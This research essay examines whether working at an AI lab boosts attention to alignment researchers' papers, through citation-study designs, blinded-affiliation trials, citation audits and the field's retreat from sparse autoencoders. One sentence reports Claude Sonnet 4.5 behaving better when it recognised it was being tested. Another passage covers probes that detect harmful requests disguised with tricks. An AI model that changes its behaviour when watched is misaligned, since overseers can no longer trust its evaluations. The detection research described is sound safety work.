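The next two numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for alignment. Let the difference in log citations have a standard deviation of 1. Even if moving has no effect, about a third of the papers would then have less than 0.37 times or more than 2.7 times as many citations as their match. Let the differences for two papers by the same author have a correlation of 0.3, since an author's papers tend to gain or lose readers together. The standard error of the average difference is then

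√((1 + 4 × 0.3)/300) ≈ 0.086

The study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors at the usual 5 percent threshold. That is 0.24 on the log scale, or a 27 percent boost in citations. Someone who treated the 300 papers as independent would wrongly conclude that the study could detect a boost as small as 18 percent.

With the same assumptions, other designs could detect the following:

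| Researchers who moved | Earlier papers each | Smallest boost with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 44% |
| 60 | 5 | 27% |
| 60 | 10 | 25% |
| 120 | 5 | 18% |
| 380 | 5 | 10% |

Adding researchers to the sample helps much more than adding papers by the same researchers. This is a problem in a small field, since one count put the three labs' safety staff at about 85 in September 2025. People who have since joined or left would add to the sample, but many may not have published five papers before moving.

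The Howard Hughes appointment raised citations by about 35 percent for papers published the year before it, but by only about 9 percent across all papers published before it. If lab jobs have similar effects, a study of 60 researchers would probably be too small to detect the average boost. It could also fail to detect the boost to recent papers, because many of the researchers would have only one recent paper. Finding no effect would therefore rule out a large status effect on old papers, but not a modest one.

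The main threat to this study is that labs hire people whose work is about to be noticed. A hiring team may have read unpublished drafts, spoken to referees and guessed which subjects would soon be popular. If it guesses well, the new employee's old papers will gain citations after the move even if no reader cares about the lab's name. Matching papers on their past citations controls for differences that were already visible, but not for what only the hiring team knew.

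In studies of other job moves, a career that was already rising can easily look like the effect of the new job. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* followed 4,751 AI researchers who left universities for companies. After the move, they ranked on average about 5 percentile points higher in yearly citations than similar academics who stayed, and this lead shrank by about 0.7 points a year. But the study matched people on their average output and citations, not on whether these were already rising.

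Yan and Ni (2026), in *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, studied 11,535 academics who changed universities in the United States. After adjusting for earlier trends, they found that most of the apparent gains from moving disappeared. When they compared movers with colleagues from the same department, rank and PhD cohort, the effect on citations was close to zero. This is a warning about method more than evidence against a status effect at the labs, because the study covered only universities and did not track citations to old papers separately.

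A better comparison group would be researchers the labs also wanted to hire. Those who turned down an offer would be ideal, but a lab would have to reveal who they were. Researchers who joined a lab a year or two later are easier to find, and their citations from before they joined could serve as the comparison.

The timing of the boost also offers a clue. A status effect can start only when readers learn about the new job, which may be months after the offer, so a rise before then would suggest that the lab had noticed a paper that was already gaining attention. This clue is rough because someone who reads a paper today may not cite it until next year.

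A new job also brings new colleagues, who may cite a paper because they know its author. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) found that before moving abroad, scholars received slightly more citations from their old country than from their new one, and that the reverse was true afterward. A study of alignment should therefore count citations from the new employer separately. It should also check for people who found the old paper through the author's newer work at the lab. They may have no special respect for the lab, and the newer work may have gained its readers through the lab's resources.

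### What happens when readers can't see the affiliation?

A trial could measure the effect of a lab's name by hiding it from some readers. LessWrong could email subscribers a list of new papers and decide at random whether each person sees the authors' affiliations. It could also compare a lab's name with a university's, without misleading anyone, by using papers with authors at both and showing each reader only one of the two names.

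The email trial should count how many people open each paper, because names seem to matter most before people start reading. If 10 percent open a paper listed with no affiliation and 12 percent open it with a lab's name, the trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. LessWrong's list of more than 30,000 subscribers is large enough. A separate group should agree to read and rate whatever paper they get, because people who open a paper for its name may also rate it more generously.

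*Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came close to such a comparison without running a trial. It covered more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. Review was double-blind, but some papers were already online as preprints, so reviewers could find out who had written them. For each step up a ten-step scale of the prestige of authors' institutions, ratings rose by 0.071 points for papers with preprints and by 0.050 points for the others. From the bottom to the top of that scale, the difference between the two groups adds up to about 0.19 points on a rating scale from 0 to 10.

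The effect is small, but it was largest near the borderline for acceptance, where a fraction of a point can matter. The estimate may be too high, because authors who posted preprints came from more prestigious institutions and may have differed in other ways. However, a software bug exposed authors' identities at the conference in November 2025, and if some reviewers of the supposedly anonymous papers looked, that would have narrowed the gap.

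Zhao and colleagues also ran a controlled version with language models as reviewers. They gave five models the same 600 submissions with different descriptions of the author. Four rated the submissions 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as "a senior researcher well known in the field" instead of a less established one. The description also mentioned more than 100,000 citations, a much stronger signal of status than a name on a title page. The experiment did not test lab names.

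Hiding affiliations is becoming harder. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a language model a paper's title and abstract and asked which of five specialists had written it. The model ranked the right person first 42 percent of the time. Twenty graduate researchers did so 11 percent of the time, below the 20 percent expected from guessing. A reviewer would not normally have a shortlist of five, but to recognise a lab's paper they need to identify only the employer, and a mention of an unreleased model would be enough.

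A trial should ask participants at the end where they think each paper came from. It should still compare all participants according to what they were shown, because dropping those who guessed correctly would leave a group that probably knows the field less well. Keeping them would make the measured effect somewhat too small, but researchers could estimate by how much from the share of correct guesses.

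If readers in the trial lose interest when the name is removed, they rely on it, but they could be right to do so. As Strevens argued, a good record is a reason to trust someone's next result. Researchers could test this by checking later which papers' findings other groups had confirmed. If findings from lab papers were confirmed no more often than those from outside papers with the same blind ratings, readers were giving the name too much weight.

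### Did the people who cited a result check it?

An audit of citations would show how much of the attention to a result came from people who had tested it. It might take 20 well-known findings from labs and 20 from outsiders, and draw 50 citing papers at random for each, or 2,000 in all. Two people who do not know where each finding came from would sort the citations into four groups:

- The citing authors repeated the experiment or tested the claim in a new setting.
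- They used the method or software.
- They repeated the claim without testing it.
- They disputed it.

Auditors would also record whether the citing paper described the finding correctly. Greenberg's study of citations in research on a muscle disease found that a claim could gain authority while authors ignored or misreported the data against it, so auditors should look for contrary results and check who cites them.

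If people repeat labs' claims more often per test than other researchers' claims, they are taking the labs' claims more on trust. The labs' reputations may not be the reason, since outsiders can't test claims about models they can't use. The fairest comparison would therefore include only findings on models that anyone can download. The audit could also compare how quickly people stopped citing findings as true after those findings failed a test.

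Azoulay and colleagues did a rough version of this. They worried that an honour might bring only "ceremonial" citations from people with no real interest in the work. After the appointments, a slightly larger share of citations came from papers on closely related subjects, and there was no clear change in how many came from people who had never cited the scientist before. They tentatively concluded that the extra citations were genuine. But they classified the citing papers using databases, without reading them, and even an expert in the same field can repeat a claim without checking it.

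### The retreat from sparse autoencoders

The field has already had something like a failed replication at one of the labs. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, became very popular after Anthropic's 2023 paper. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes them as the "hot topic" of mechanistic interpretability for a year and a half, and says that few studies had rigorously compared them with simpler methods.

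In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported such a comparison. They wanted to detect harmful user requests, including ones disguised with tricks that the detector had not seen in training. A linear probe using all of the activity at one point in the model was almost perfect. A classifier using a single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed about half of the gap.

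The team announced that it was giving basic research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. But the autoencoders had helped the team find misleading patterns in its own data, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

Other groups reached similar conclusions at about the same time, so the retreat did not depend on one experiment. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match some of the autoencoders' apparent successes, including finding misleading patterns in data. But two of the five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, were also on the DeepMind team, so the two studies should not count as fully independent. Researchers at Stanford separately found that simple methods were better than autoencoders at steering a model's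 behaviour.

Not everyone accepted the conclusion. In a discussion of the DeepMind post, Sam Marks argued that even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not beat ordinary probes at this task, so failing at it was weak evidence against the method. Nanda replied that the decision rested on several failed applications, known flaws in the features, and the difficulty of finding convincing successes. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher agarriga still considered the method promising, though it had not helped in their own work. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a later reply to the Stanford result, a paper whose title claims that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple methods at steering.

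In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team went further and dropped complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a practical task and trying the simplest methods first. In one of its examples, Anthropic researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving better because it recognised a test. Their best method used a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it.

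Researchers elsewhere kept working on the method. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding*, part of its 2025 survey of the field, estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people were working on it full time, and lists more than 40 outputs. The estimate is rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*. The list is also a poor guide to how people reacted when Nanda's team cut back, because Nanda is an author of 12 of the outputs and many of these projects probably began before that decision.

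Criticism of the method continued in February 2026, when *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues) tested four designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the features, although they captured about 71 percent of the variation in the data. Five of the six authors had a reason to defend the method, because they had earlier published a study that used sparse autoencoders to interpret reasoning models.

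By October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) had reviewed 138 studies, most of them from 2024 onwards. That total doesn't show whether interest was rising or falling. A count by year would also have to allow for the growth of the whole field. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 370 AI safety papers in 2024 and 744 in 2025, so a method with the same number of papers in both years would have lost about half its share.

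Funding is harder to trace than papers. Nobody seems to have published figures on grants for sparse autoencoders before and after DeepMind's announcement, and a single estimate of staff numbers cannot show a trend. Public grant databases would help only if the grant descriptions named the method, and the labs do not publish their budgets for it.

### Would a slow response mean that the field is stuck?

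Lock-in happens when people stay with a method because they have already invested in it, or because others use it, even after the evidence has turned against it. If most groups kept using sparse autoencoders for tasks on which simpler methods had done better, that would suggest lock-in. A slow fall in the number of papers would not be enough to suggest it, because students have to finish their theses, conferences take months to review submissions, and some researchers have reasons to disagree with DeepMind. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of DeepMind's new approach, argues that judging interpretability by its performance on practical tasks favours whatever beats the simple methods, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

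A quick response would show that researchers can easily leave a method, but not whether they had examined the evidence or copied DeepMind. The Stanford result offers a way to check. If interest barely changed after Stanford researchers published a negative result but dropped after DeepMind did, DeepMind's status would be a likely cause. The drop could also have happened because DeepMind combined several results and announced what it would do about them.

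One useful check is to look separately at people who started using sparse autoencoders after the negative results. They had no old projects to finish, so their choices better reflect current opinion. If they were responding to the evidence, they should have avoided tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where probes did better, and chosen ones such as searching a model for unexpected features, where even DeepMind still considered the method useful. If they were copying others, they would have taken up or avoided sparse autoencoders as a whole, whatever they wanted to use them for.

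The history before 2025 is better evidence of lock-in than anything since. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and mostly measured how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity. The team later wrote in a post that this had revealed little about whether they were useful, and that testing them on practical tasks would have settled the question sooner. Linear probes were already familiar and took little compute, so a lack of resources does not explain the delay. Researchers at MATS had found in 2023 that probes were very good at classification, though they had not compared them with sparse autoencoders. One of these researchers wrote after DeepMind's post that the finding should probably have received more attention. It had appeared only as a figure in a longer paper on another subject.
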